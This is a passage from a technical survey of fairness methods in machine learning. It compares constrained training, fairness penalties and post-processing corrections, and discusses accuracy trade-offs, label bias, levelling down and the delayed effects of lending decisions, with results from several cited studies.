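Fairness limits usually concern counts of decisions, which have no useful slope. A developer could use a smooth stand-in for the count in both updates, but the method would then enforce a limit on the stand-in, and the real gap might still be too large. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, observed that only the update to the model's parameters requires a slope. They therefore use the stand-in for that update and the true count to update the weight, which requires only a measurement. If the stand-in is zero while the approval gap is still 30 points, as can happen with the linear penalty, the weight keeps rising.

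Their method, like the game of Kearns and colleagues, may produce a collection of models, with one drawn at random for each person. In the cosine example, using x = π/2 for 60% of decisions and x = 0 for the other 40% gives an average failing of 0.6 and an average task loss of 0.4, half that of the best single model. But 60% of people would face a model with the greatest possible failing. Cotter and colleagues reduce the collection to at most one more model than there are constraints. They also test single models, which have no theoretical guarantees.

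On the COMPAS records, they allowed the true positive rate for black, white, male or female defendants to exceed the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points. An ordinary network exceeded this limit by up to 10.8 points on test data. Their collection of networks exceeded it by 1.1 points, and error rose only from 31.1% to 31.7%. A single network from a simpler version of the method met the limit with an error of 31.0%. When they used a stand-in for both updates and kept the last network, the excess on the training data was 12.7 points, slightly more than with no constraint.

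The improvement didn't always carry over to new data. On the Adult data, the same method cut the excess from 8.0 to 1.8 points on the training data but left it at about 5.6 points on the test data. One of the constraints was measured on only 345 black people with high incomes in the training set. In a Google task with separate limits for 16 countries, the method met every limit on the training data but missed at least one by 9 points on the test data.

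Another way to meet a limit on decisions is to use a stand-in for them that is accurate enough. Khatti and colleagues limited the ratio between two groups' approval rates. When they used an ordinary S-shaped curve in place of the yes-or-no decision, the true ratio fell well short of the limit. When they made the curve 50 times steeper, so that nearly every score counted as almost 0 or 1, the true ratio matched the limit closely.

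### How reliable constrained training is

The census study by Kliachkin and colleagues mainly compared methods for constrained training. They found no existing algorithm guaranteed to work for neural networks under fairness limits calculated from samples of data, so they ran four promising ones ten times each on the Oklahoma data.

One algorithm, Stochastic Ghost, gave erratic results from run to run. Another, Stochastic Switching Subgradient, trains on the task while the model meets the fairness limit and on fairness when it doesn't. It kept within the limit but learned the task poorly, and it was as sensitive to its settings as any penalty. Halving one of its step sizes, from 0.05 to 0.025, lowered the task loss from 0.626 to 0.469 but raised the violation from zero to 0.018, nearly as much as with no fairness measures.

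The two algorithms based on the augmented Lagrangian offered the best compromise. With one of them, test error rose from 20.9% to 22.3%, while the researchers' measure of departure from equalized odds fell from 0.155 to 0.108. Across 12 combinations of settings, the task loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46, but the average violation ranged from 0.007 to 0.028. Constrained methods are therefore only partly easy to tune, because settings that do little harm to the main task may still determine whether the model is fair.

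The penalty worked better in a second experiment, on Virginia residents in five marital-status groups. As its weight rose from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5, the worst violation fell smoothly from 0.030 to 0.001 to zero, and the tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods. On test data, however, the model trained with it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people.

### When a penalty is the better choice

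The case for constraints is strongest when a requirement is not negotiable. If a regulator says that a gap may not exceed 10 points, training with a penalty can still produce a gap of 12 points in exchange for better predictions, which an inspector would consider a breach. A limit is also easier to discuss. Cotter and colleagues point out that a requirement to find 80% of the relevant cases in India means the same thing whether it is the only constraint or one of a hundred, whereas the weights of several penalties interact.

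Many ethical goals have no clear threshold. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more natural for these, because a limit would draw a sharper line than the problem justifies. Under a limit of 10 points, a lender with a gap of 9.9 points gains nothing by reducing it to 2, even if that would cost almost nothing. If the gap is 10.1 points, the lender has to remove the extra tenth of a point whatever the cost. Under a penalty, the lender always has a reason to make cheap improvements and can forgo very expensive ones.

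A limit may also be impossible to meet. If every available model has a gap of at least 0.12 and the limit is 0.10, the second update adds at least 0.02 times the step size to λ in every round, so the task counts for less and less. Cotter and colleagues recommend leaving some slack in such limits so that training can find a model that meets them.

It matters whether a constraint's slack is written as a ratio or as a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose a rule says that no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 8%, the limit is 10%, so a model with a 12% rate for one group breaks the rule. The model could comply by producing more false positives for everyone else until the overall rate reached 10%, which would raise the limit to 12.5% without helping that group. Cotter and colleagues report that, in their experience, a fixed allowance in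 percentage points is more likely to give reasonable results for many constraints. It weakens the incentive to add errors but doesn't remove it, because the limit still rises by one point, instead of 1.25, for each point added to the overall rate.

Even well-worded limits can produce a useless model. Khatti and colleagues trained a network on the Adult data under two fairness limits, and it met both almost exactly. But its accuracy was 69% for men and 89% for women, nearly the same as predicting "low income" for everyone.

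### An automatic search that still needs a value judgement

In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness research has neglected penalties. They think some social and regulatory settings need a limit on unfairness while others need a trade-off, and that constrained methods are prone to instability and require a lot of computation. They tested penalties on the records of 67,901 American patients with kidney disease, of whom 2,817 developed kidney failure in 2019.

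An ordinary model identified 38% of the patients whose kidneys would fail. Compared with white patients, its true positive rate was 6 points lower for black patients, 8 points lower for Hispanic non-white patients and 15 points lower for Asian patients. The researchers gave each of these three groups its own penalty weight. Very heavy weights would have reversed the disparity, because the penalty keeps rewarding a higher rate in the three groups and a lower one among white patients even after the rates match. They therefore drew many sets of weights at random, trained a model with each, and kept the set with the highest score:

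score = −[α × unfairness remaining + (1 − α) × accuracy lost]

The first quantity is a fraction of the ordinary model's unfairness. The second is a fraction of the distance from the ordinary model's 95% accuracy down to 50%. The search replaces three numbers that are hard to interpret with one that looks easier, α, which the user has to choose. But α = 0.5 makes removing all of the unfairness worth a loss of up to 45 points of accuracy, which is not an even balance in any obvious sense. Even α = 0.1 makes it worth a loss of 5 points.

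With one way of averaging over the groups, every α from 0.1 to 0.99 led to the same model. Its accuracy was still 95%, and the disparities for black and Hispanic non-white patients had disappeared, but Asian patients remained 10 points behind. The user's choice of how to combine the three groups into one figure had more effect than α. When the score used the worst-off group instead of an average, some models reduced the Asian disparity to between 2 and 4 points, but they identified only 27% to 32% of all patients whose kidneys would fail.

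Nakamoto and colleagues also tried existing constrained methods, which did badly. The comparison is weak because they ran those methods with a few preset limits or weights and otherwise default settings, but used a search to tune the penalties. One constrained model had an accuracy of 96% and almost no unfairness, which would have given it a higher score than any of the penalised models. The researchers rejected it because it identified only 14% of the patients whose kidneys would fail, which the score doesn't measure.

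## What a penalty costs in accuracy and who pays

A model can be accurate overall and have a small gap between groups while finding far fewer of the people who need help, as happened with the kidney model that Nakamoto and colleagues rejected. To judge a penalty's effect, a developer has to check both how much worse the model predicts overall and whom the extra mistakes harm.

### When a trade-off is unavoidable

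A fairness limit can't raise the best accuracy a lender can achieve on the data as labelled, because it only narrows the set of models the lender can choose from. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, call this intuitive but question how much it matters.

Accuracy falls unless the most accurate model already meets the fairness limit. When base rates differ between groups, even a perfect model violates demographic parity. Menon and Williamson proved that maximum accuracy and fairness are compatible only when the outcome is independent of the protected attribute, according to a summary in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025).

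The loss of accuracy depends on how much of the useful information also distinguishes the groups. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, derive this for models that predict a number. Suppose a lender uses only income to predict how much a customer will repay. The variation in repayments has three parts: g comes from the difference in average income between groups, w from differences in income within groups, and n from everything else. Income explains (g + w) / (g + w + n) of the variation. If the lender uses only each person's income relative to the group average, the share drops to w / (g + w + n). With w and n both equal to 1, the share falls from 56% to 44% when g is 0.25, and from 83% to 17% when g is 4.

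Lin and Booth found a similar pattern for yes-or-no predictions in simulations with 1,000 people. When the outcome depended mainly on a feature found in 10% of one group and 40% of the other, error ranged from about 10% to 30% as the penalty weight rose from 0 to 3. When the outcome depended mainly on a feature equally common in both groups, error stayed between about 18% and 25%.

A trade-off can also arise when the available data separate repayers from defaulters less clearly in one group than in another. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that, in that case, imposing a group fairness criterion on the best classifier reduces accuracy for at least one group. Collecting more informative features can reduce the trade-off. For example, a lender with few bank records for group B might ask for records of rent payments.

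These results concern the best possible models, which developers seldom have. A model that is far from the best can become fairer without losing accuracy, as in the Oklahoma census experiment, or even become both fairer and more accurate. Wick and colleagues also mention that a fairness constraint might limit a model's complexity and so help it predict new cases, as ordinary regularization does.

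### When the records are wrong

If the labels are biased, a penalty can lower measured accuracy while raising true accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group would repay, but the lender's records wrongly list 30 of group B's repayers as defaulters, perhaps because staff wrote off their late payments sooner.

| Model | Approved in A and B | Errors according to the records | True errors |
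|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 50 and 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Approves 30 more in B, all of them repayers | 50 and 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Approves 30 more in B at random | 50 and 50 | 30 | about 38 |

Both models with equal approval rates appear 15 percentage points less accurate than the first model, but one is perfect and only the other is in fact worse. Equalizing approval rates improves actual accuracy here only if more than half of the extra approvals go to people who would repay. That is plausible if the recording errors were random, because repayers wrongly recorded as non-repayers would resemble the correctly recorded ones, and a model would rank them next.

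Wick and colleagues used the COMPAS records to test how label bias affects the measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They treated the reoffending labels as the truth, removed records until both groups had the same reoffending rate, and then added bias to the labels used for training. Their penalty was the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones. Their advantage over an ordinary model on the original labels grew as the researchers added more bias.

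This result depends heavily on the equal base rates. When the researchers left the groups' base rates unchanged, fairness reduced accuracy even against the original labels when label bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large. Real COMPAS data can't show which case applies, because they omit crimes that the police never solved.

A dataset with two sets of labels avoids some of this guesswork. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes data on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested on biased labels, but when tested on the unbiased labels, their accuracy rose with fairness. The methods that did best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who chooses a method by testing on biased labels may choose the wrong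 one. These results come from only one dataset.

The criterion also has to suit the type of error in the records. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies records that wrongly mark some of one group's positives as negatives, and proves that training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier under certain conditions. Equalized odds can't recover it in the loan example. A perfect model approves every recorded repayer in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity, but it also approves 30 of the 80 people in group B whom the records call defaulters. Its false positive rate therefore appears to be 37.5% in group B and zero in group A, which violates equalized odds. Demographic parity allows the perfect model in this example, but the paper finds that it isn't a reliable remedy either.

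Selection bias, or bias in who gets into the data, is a separate problem. When Wick and colleagues made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data, two fairness methods that relied on training statistics overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. Applying the penalty to unlabelled data from the whole population kept the two groups' approval rates almost equal. *How to be fair?* (2024) questions their results on selection bias and reports that reweighting the training examples corrects selection bias but not label bias.

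### How large the measured losses are

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that had too few resources to help everyone. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, they report that reducing disparities lowered accuracy only negligibly.

One likely reason is that such a programme can become fairer by swapping people near the cut-off. If it replaces ten people who each have a 52% chance of needing help with ten who each have a 50% chance, it will reach 0.2 fewer people in need on average. If the next people in line each had only a 20% chance, it would reach 3.2 fewer.

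Lin and Booth compared several methods on COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute. The equalized odds gap here is the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68.1% | 24.2 points |
| Fairness constraint using recorded race | 67.4% | 15.4 |
| Lin and Booth's method, penalty weight 0.3 | 67.8% | 13.0 |
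| Artificial records to balance the groups | 60.1% | 20.3 |
| Removing features related to race | 59.5% | 20.5 |

Lin and Booth's method cut the gap by almost half and lost 0.3 points of accuracy, which is less than accuracy varied between random splits of the data. Removing features related to race lost 8.6 points and left most of the gap. Deleting a feature discards all its information about reoffending, while a penalty can keep the part that doesn't depend on race.

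The penalty doesn't account for the whole result, because the method first subtracts from each feature the part that group membership predicts. The method also doesn't use recorded race, but estimates it poorly from age, sex, crime rate and the COMPAS score. Given one person from each group, the estimate would rank them correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Surprisingly, the method did as well as a constraint that uses recorded race. With only five random splits, the difference between 13.0 and 15.4 points may be due to chance.

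On the Adult income data, the same method reduced the gap in approval rates from 8.9 to 5.8 points and accuracy from 85.6% to 83.7%. Lin and Booth describe this as bringing the gap to near zero with a loss of about 1% in accuracy, but most of the gap remained and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Still, both datasets suggest that a moderate penalty can lower accuracy only slightly, and that a crude fairness method can lower it a lot without being very fair.

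### Closing a gap by making everyone worse off

Suppose a cancer model has a recall (true positive rate) of 90% in one group and 70% in another. A penalty on the gap falls to zero if recall rises to 90% in the second group. It also falls to zero if recall drops to 70% in the first. This change, called levelling down, means the model misses 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group and detects no more in the second. If recall falls to 60% in both groups, both are worse off and the penalty is still zero.

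Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that this happens in practice. They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as glasses or a smile, in the CelebA photographs, and compared people labelled male with everyone else. One of the methods they tested was a penalty on the squared difference between the two groups' average scores for people who had the attribute. These are average percentages before and after each method:

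| Method | Recall, better group | Recall, worse group | Gap in recall | Accuracy, less accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 | 90.1 → 87.9 |
| FairMixup, which trains on blends of the groups | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 | 91.4 → 86.4 |
| Reweighting the examples | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 | 89.5 → 89.1 |
| Separate classifiers on shared features | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 | 89.5 → 88.9 |

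The penalty removed more than two thirds of the gap by making the model find fewer true cases in both groups. A report that gave only the gap and the overall accuracy, which fell from 92.5% to 91.1%, would have made this look like a reasonable trade-off. For every method, the researchers had chosen the point in training at which the less accurate group did best, so a careless choice of stopping point doesn't explain the result.

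Zietlow and colleagues conclude that every existing method they tested further reduced accuracy for the group that already had lower accuracy. That is true, but the last two rows look different if recall matters more than accuracy. Separate classifiers raised recall in both groups but also produced more false alarms. For cancer screening, many people would call that an improvement.

Their explanation fits the MinDiff experiments, in which the penalty had nothing left to correct once a network had memorised its training data. They divide error into three parts: noise in the labels, bias (error from a model too simple for its task) and variance (error from learning from one particular sample). A small model's error is mostly noise and bias, which also appear in the training data, so a penalty can act on them. A large image network's remaining error is variance, and the gap between the two groups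 on new images is roughly the difference in their variances.

The gap can still shrink, because anything that damages the network pushes it towards random guessing, which treats both groups alike. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that the penalty damages the network by adding noise to the training updates. The penalty's formula may also contribute. If the average scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the squared difference is 0.01, and halving every score reduces it to 0.0025 without treating the groups any more alike.

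### The argument against levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the problem goes well beyond image classifiers. Their case can be set out in six steps:

1. Any pair of equal rates satisfies a parity measure, including 0% and 0%, so developers need a second standard for choosing a model. They normally use accuracy.
2. The most accurate way to equalise the rates usually lowers the better-off group's rate as well as raising the other's.
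3. When a high rate is valuable in itself, as with finding cancers, lowering it harms people.
4. Lowering it does not cause the other group's improvement, so nobody benefits from this harm.
5. Such a harm is justified only if equality is worth having for its own sake or if the harm has good indirect effects.
6. Developers who enforce parity rarely show that either condition holds, so levelling down can rarely be justified.

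Changing a classifier's least certain predictions adds the least error, and each further change affects a more certain one. Suppose, therefore, that moving a group's recall by u points adds u² units of error, and that one group's recall is 90% and the other's is 70%. Raising the second group to 90% adds 400 units. Moving both groups to 80% adds 100 + 100 = 200, so a developer who wants parity and accuracy will choose 80%. Mittelstadt and colleagues checked this with the tutorial code of two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360. In each case the toolkit raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the other group's. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the reduction was necessary.

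They acknowledge that a strict egalitarian, who values equality in itself, can accept the harm. On that view, abolishing all public housing would be good in one respect, because it would remove inequality among tenants. Few philosophers hold this view without also caring about welfare, and many share the intuition that an outcome can't be better if it is better for nobody.

A second defence of levelling down is that unequal treatment stigmatises people, so ending it helps them even if they receive nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues answer that levelling down can itself be an insult. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The pools were then closed to everyone, but the message to black residents was much the same as it had been under segregation.

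The strongest defences of levelling down concern its indirect benefits. Colleges that spend heavily on prestigious men's sports can't afford to spend as much on everyone, so equality requires some cuts. Levelling down can also be a protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents welcomed the decision. A developer might similarly withhold a model that works well only for the better-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such reasons in principle, but object that fairness methods don't account for them and that making predictions worse doesn't by itself start a campaign.

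The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. If a clinic has only 1,000 scans to offer, each scan it withholds from one group can go to the other, so the first group's loss does make the second group's gain possible. The programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied have limits of this kind. The argument is much stronger for a diagnosis that costs almost nothing to give to one more patient.

### Minimum rates and the worst-off group

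Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require each group to reach at least a stated recall, precision or rate of positive decisions. As a penalty, this would charge for each group's shortfall below the minimum and nothing else. Another option is to penalise the loss of whichever group is worst off. The three objectives rank the same cancer models differently:

| Recall in the two groups | Gap | Total shortfall below 75% | Missed cancers in the worst-off group |
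|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 5 points | 30% |
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 10 | 30% |
| 80% and 80% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 92% and 76% | 16 | 0 | 24% |

The levelled-down model, which scores 70% for both groups, has a gap penalty of zero. Its shortfall penalty is the highest in the table, and its worst-group penalty is no lower than the original model's. The last model improves on the original for both groups, but it would still rank below the levelled-down model under a heavy enough gap penalty.

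On the Adult data, enforcing demographic parity steadily reduced the rate of positive decisions for men. When a minimum rate was enforced instead, the rate for women rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. For the same degree of equality, this generally reduced accuracy more than demographic parity did. Mittelstadt and colleagues also tried a compromise that lost less accuracy. It raised the women's rate to the level ordinary parity would have given them and left the men's rate unchanged. They measured all of this on the training data, so the results show which outcomes the constraint favors, but not how well it works on new people.

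A model can meet any minimum recall rate by predicting cancer for everybody, which gives each group a recall of 100%. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging models by their accuracy on the worst-off group, because false alarms lower accuracy. In *What is Fair?*, Lees, Balashankar and Subramanian (2019) likewise look for Pareto-efficient models, because strict equality can degrade performance unevenly when the data are skewed.

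A worst-group objective still needs data that the model hasn't memorised. Zietlow and colleagues used a separate evaluation set to find the worst-off group during training, then generated artificial images of people in that group. With two groups defined by gender, accuracy in the worse-off group rose only from 90.1% to 90.4%, and the gap in recall widened from 12.5 to 14.3 points. The results were much better with four groups, defined by gender and by whether the person had the attribute being predicted. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in recall fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Four groups worked better because a model's accuracy at detecting glasses among men who wear them is its recall for men, so protecting the worst-off of the four groups also protects recall.

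This objective can also reduce accuracy. If the worst-off group can't improve much, a heavy enough penalty will make the model much less accurate for other groups in exchange for a tiny gain for that one. Zietlow and colleagues also recommend collecting more data on the worst-off group, which avoids some of this conflict but requires time and money rather than a change to the loss function.

### Loans that lower credit scores

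Raising a group's loan approval rate helps its members only if the loans leave them better off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models what happens to borrowers after they are approved. Each applicant has a credit score that determines their chance of repaying. Repaying raises the borrower's score and earns the bank money. Defaulting lowers the score by more than repaying would have raised it, and the bank loses money.

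Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. For an applicant with repayment chance r, the expected change is 75r − 150(1 − r), which is positive when r is above two thirds. If the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it expects a profit only when r is above 80%. An unconstrained bank therefore lends only to applicants whose scores would rise on average, so it never lowers a group's average score. Liu and colleagues prove this for any bank that needs a higher repayment chance to profit than the borrower needs for an expected score gain.

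Now let group A have 500 applicants, of whom 400 have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest 40%. Group B has 100 applicants: 20 with a 90% chance, 20 with 70% and 60 with 40%. The bank makes as much money as each rule allows:

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 400 | 20 | +10.5 points |
| Equal opportunity | 254 | 40 | +12 |
| Demographic parity | 400 | 80 | −12 |

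The bank could meet demographic parity by cutting lending in group A, but that group is large and profitable, so the bank makes more money by approving 80% of both groups and accepting losses in B. Forty of the new borrowers in B have only a 40% chance of repaying, and their scores fall by an average of 60 points. If the common rate had been 60%, B's average score would not have changed. Liu and colleagues call the graph of a group's average score against its approval rate the outcome curve. The average score rises with the approval rate up to a point, then falls, and eventually drops below where it started.

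Equal opportunity does better for group B in this example, but it harms group A. The bank refuses 146 people in A with a 90% chance of repaying, because matching their acceptance rate in B would cost it more than refusing them. Group B's 20 extra loans didn't depend on those refusals, so this is levelling down again. Equal opportunity isn't always safer for the protected group, either. Liu and colleagues show that both criteria can produce improvement, no change or decline, depending on the score distributions, and that replacing the constraint with a penalty leads to the same conclusions.

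They also ran simulations with FICO credit scores from 2003, under several assumptions about the bank's profits and about how scores change. The results agreed with the theory. The score distributions were real, but the effects of lending were assumed, so the simulations show that the harm is possible with realistic groups but not how often it has happened.

The conclusion assumes that the bank estimates repayment correctly and that a refusal leaves the applicant no worse off. If the bank had underestimated the 60 weakest applicants in group B, and they actually had a 70% chance of repaying, parity would have raised the group's average score by 15 points. Liu and colleagues confirm that such errors make a fairness criterion less likely to do harm. If refused applicants turned to a more expensive lender and ended up 60 points worse off, the extra loans would do no net damage.

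The model also covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues discuss a more hopeful result from Hu and Chen's labour-market model, which covers a longer period. In that model, imposing demographic parity in a temporary job market leads to lasting equality in the permanent one. Workers have time to respond to better opportunities, whereas borrowers in the lending model can only repay or default.

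Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct objective, raising the protected group's average score as far as possible while keeping the bank's profit above some minimum. In the example, the bank would make 40 loans in group B and could keep all 400 in group A. But that objective requires knowing how a loan affects the borrower. If the middle applicants in B had a 60% chance of repaying instead of 70%, the 20 additional loans would lower their scores by an average of 15 points.

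## Penalising during training compared with correcting decisions afterwards

Theory and experiments give surprisingly little support, at least for tabular data, to the idea that a penalty during training works better than correcting a finished model's decisions, for example with a separate cut-off for each group. Researchers have often assumed that it does. The overview *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that methods that act during training typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the model optimises for both together.

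### What a correction does

Equal opportunity needs only one cut-off per group, since the lender can lower one group's cut-off until the true positive rates match. Equalized odds is harder because moving a cut-off changes the true positive rate and the false positive rate together, so the method of Hardt and colleagues sometimes has to make random decisions.

In the original loan example, both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, but the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. If the lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the most accurate way to equalise both rates is to approve 16% of group B's rejected applicants at random and reject 4% of its approved ones at random. Group B then has 16 approved repayers, as before, and 16 approved non-repayers instead of 4. Total errors rise from 28 to 40, and nobody in group A is better off. If the lender let the rates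 differ by 5 percentage points, the total would be about 36. With the scores behind the decisions, it could usually make fewer errors by changing decisions near the cut-off instead of picking people at random.

### Why a good score can be enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting decisions afterwards can do as well as training for fairness if the score is each applicant's true chance of repaying, given everything in the application and the applicant's group. Two people from the same group who both have a 70% chance may differ in income and address, but those details don't help predict any further whether they will repay. If a rule approves one and rejects the other, the lender can replace it with a rule that gives both the same chance of approval, and expect the same errors in each group. The best fair classifier can therefore be built from the score and the group alone. This holds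 for any fairness criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and group membership.

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the theorem also covers imperfect scores. Let d measure how far the lender's score is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference between them in the share of people above any cut-off, among people with the same group and outcome. Some corrected classifier then satisfies

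expected loss ≤ lowest loss of any fair classifier + 2√2 × d

If d is 0.01 and the loss is the error rate, the correction adds at most 2.8 percentage points of error. This bound is reassuring but loose, because competing fairness methods often differ in error by less than that.

Correcting decisions after training can fail badly if the classifier has ignored information the correction needs. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two groups and one other feature. Group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, the feature matches it for 90%, and the two are unrelated among people with the same outcome. A classifier trained only to avoid errors follows group membership and ignores the feature. Its decisions then carry no information beyond group membership, so a correction can equalise the groups' error rates only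 by treating everyone alike, which is wrong half the time. A classifier trained under a fairness constraint would follow the feature instead and be wrong 10% of the time.

A model that estimates probabilities avoids the problem. In this example it gives people in one group a score of 99% or 68%, depending on the feature, and people in the other group 32% or 1%. A cut-off of 80% in the first group and 20% in the second recovers the classifier that follows the feature. But in a second example from Woodworth and colleagues, the model is too simple to use both inputs. It uses only group membership, so no choice of cut-offs can recover the feature. They conclude that, in general, fairness has to be imposed during training.

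### Comparing 11,000 models on equal terms

Their examples show that corrections can fail, but not that they do fail on real data. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, investigated whether they do by training 11,000 models. They argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. First, researchers usually required corrections to equalise error rates exactly, which sacrifices more accuracy, while allowing their own methods to leave a gap. Second, researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could appear better only because its underlying model was better.

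To fix the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt wrote a procedure that finds the most accurate cut-offs for any permitted gap. To fix the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and gives each group new cut-offs chosen only for accuracy. The lender's two models described earlier show why this helps. One was right 86% of the time with an approval gap of 30 points, and the other was right 82% of the time with a gap of 10, so neither was better on both counts. If new cut-offs raised the second model's accuracy only to 85%, its scores would be slightly worse than the first model's. The lender would then expect the first model, corrected to a gap of 10 points, to be at least as accurate as the second was originally.

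The main experiment used five prediction tasks from US census survey data, including income, employment and health insurance. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and covered four racial groups. For each one, the researchers trained 20 combinations of model type and fairness method, with 50 random settings of each combination. Two fairness methods alter the data and three act during training, including one that tries many fixed penalty weights. They repeated the experiment with only the two largest racial groups, and added a task that used a medical survey to predict heavy use of health services.

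In each case they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data. They then corrected that one model to meet each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point. In all 11 comparisons, the corrected model matched or beat every other model on test data at every gap, within the margin of error. The correction usually took a few seconds once the scores were available, whereas one of the training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

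The winning model came from a fairness method on three of the five census tasks with four groups. Cruz and Hardt infer that those methods had found more accurate scores, possibly because they used more computation. Their result therefore supports correcting the most accurate scores available, whether or not they come from a fairness method. Some of the comparisons were also easy, because with two racial groups the most accurate model had a gap below 10 points on four of the five tasks before any correction, and below 1 point on two of them.

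The study's larger limitation is its scope. Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds on tabular data, where standard methods probably come close to the ideal score, and they assumed that the decision-maker knows everyone's group. They did not test images, text, or a smooth penalty added to a neural network's loss, such as MinDiff.

The results of a later benchmark agree in part. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on artificial records designed to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Corrections after training tended to give the steadiest trade-offs, while methods applied during training preserved accuracy but reduced disparities less.

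Correcting a model's decisions after training can increase disparity. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard threshold tool to models from eight evaluations. The tool reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the approval gap had been above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where the gap had been below 5. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the training data. Each of the five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data. A model's error rates can look misleadingly good on its training data, so the toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) enforces fairness on validation data.

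### Turning a penalty into a correction

The choice between a penalty and a correction is less sharp than it looks, because developers can use a penalty to train the correction. This is the main idea of FRAPPÉ, the method of Ţifrea and colleagues. It leaves the original model alone and adds a second, usually much simpler, model T to its score:

corrected score = original score + T(application)

Training adjusts only T, and minimises

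distance from the original scores + λ × ethics penalty

For linear regression, with the same features and training data, this gives exactly the same result as including the penalty in the original training. The best unpenalised linear model's errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so any other linear model's average squared error equals the best model's plus the average squared distance between the two models' predictions. Because the best model's error is fixed, staying close to the recorded outcomes is equivalent to staying close to the original predictions, for any penalty and any λ. Ţifrea and colleagues prove this for a wider class of simple models, including logistic regression, with a suitable measure of distance.

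The FRAPPÉ paper has no such proof for neural networks, but in its experiments FRAPPÉ matched the trade-offs of the penalties it copied, including MinDiff, on several datasets. The original model was a three-layer network and the correction was linear. On the Adult data, tracing MinDiff's trade-offs took 85 minutes with the penalty in training and 12 minutes with FRAPPÉ, including the time to train the original model. Training the correction separately from the model also explains FRAPPÉ's advantage when few people have disclosed their group.

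These results partly fill the gap that Cruz and Hardt left. Even with smooth penalties and neural networks, a linear adjustment to the model's scores could achieve almost everything that retraining the whole model did. But an adjustment trained with the penalty has the penalty's faults, including any flaw in its stand-in measure.

### Learning to tell cases apart and learning how to decide

Putting an ethical goal into training can make a model worse at that goal. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found this in cases where some errors are more serious than others. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, developers commonly multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99 during training. They can instead train without weights and apply the 99-to-1 ratio to the finished model's probabilities.

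The adjustment is simple when there are only two possible diagnoses. If the unweighted model gives a probability q of pneumonia, the adjusted output is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A probability of 1% becomes 50%, so the model now flags any patient with a risk above 1%. An ideal model trained with the weights would give the same outputs.

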